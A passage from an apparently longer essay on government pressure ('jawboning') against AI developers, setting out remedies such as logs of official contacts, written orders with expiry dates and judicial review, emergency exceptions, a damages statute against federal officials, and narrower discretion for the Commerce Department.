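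Publicity also helps, because voters can judge a demand they have heard. Voters who disliked Michael's warning in October could hold the president responsible for it, but they could not do the same for the calls before Lutnick's letter, which the two sides still describe differently. Openness cannot be the only safeguard, though, because a public threat can still coerce a company.

### Logs, written orders and damages

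One remedy is to make officials record their contacts with companies. Civil liberties groups have drafted model laws that would require federal officials to disclose when they ask a social media company to act on users' posts, what they want and why. A 2023 bill in the House of Representatives would have required reports to congressional committees. Lakier sees no reason to limit such rules to social media. A log of contacts about AI models might have settled whether Anthropic refused a request on June 12, and it would give outsiders some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. Officials could report details of an unfixed security flaw to a committee first and release them to the public later.

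Officials who want to hide a threat could leave it out of the log. Lakier therefore suggests also requiring companies to report the pressure they receive. Two separate records are harder to falsify than one, though a company that has made a deal with officials might want to keep the deal secret as much as the officials do.

Requiring written orders would deal with requests like the one to OpenAI. Officials who wanted a developer to withhold a model or restrict its customers would have to name the legal power they were using, which would give a court something to review. But the letter to Anthropic was in writing and cited a statute, and this gave the company very little protection. A useful rule would also require specific reasons and an expiry date, and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. For export controls, Congress would have to remove at least part of the exemption from ordinary judicial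 review. It could limit this change to orders that cut off customers inside the United States, where the government's claim to be managing foreign affairs is weakest.

Emergencies need an exception, because an official shouldn't have to draft a legal document while an attack is under way. Congress could let officials make urgent requests by phone, which would lapse after, say, three days unless put in writing. The company could still choose to keep the model offline after that, but an official who wanted it to would have to sign the order.

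Victims of jawboning also need a reason to sue. A federal statute lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but no equivalent covers federal officials. Lakier proposes that Congress pass one covering this kind of coercion. It would help someone whose opinions or chatbot answers the government had suppressed, unless courts granted the official immunity, as they did with Vullo. It would do less for a developer told to delay a model, unless Congress also covered officials who knowingly exceed their statutory powers.

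Lakier considers giving officials less discretion perhaps the most important remedy. David Bazelon, a judge who heard many appeals against the Federal Communications Commission, concluded that its pressure on broadcasters came from its largely uncontrolled power to grant or deny licences. Congress could limit when Commerce may control a single company's model by letter, for example by requiring evidence of a specific foreign user or a specific danger. Officials would lose some flexibility to respond to unforeseen threats, but they would also find it harder to frighten a company with a power that plainly didn't apply to it.
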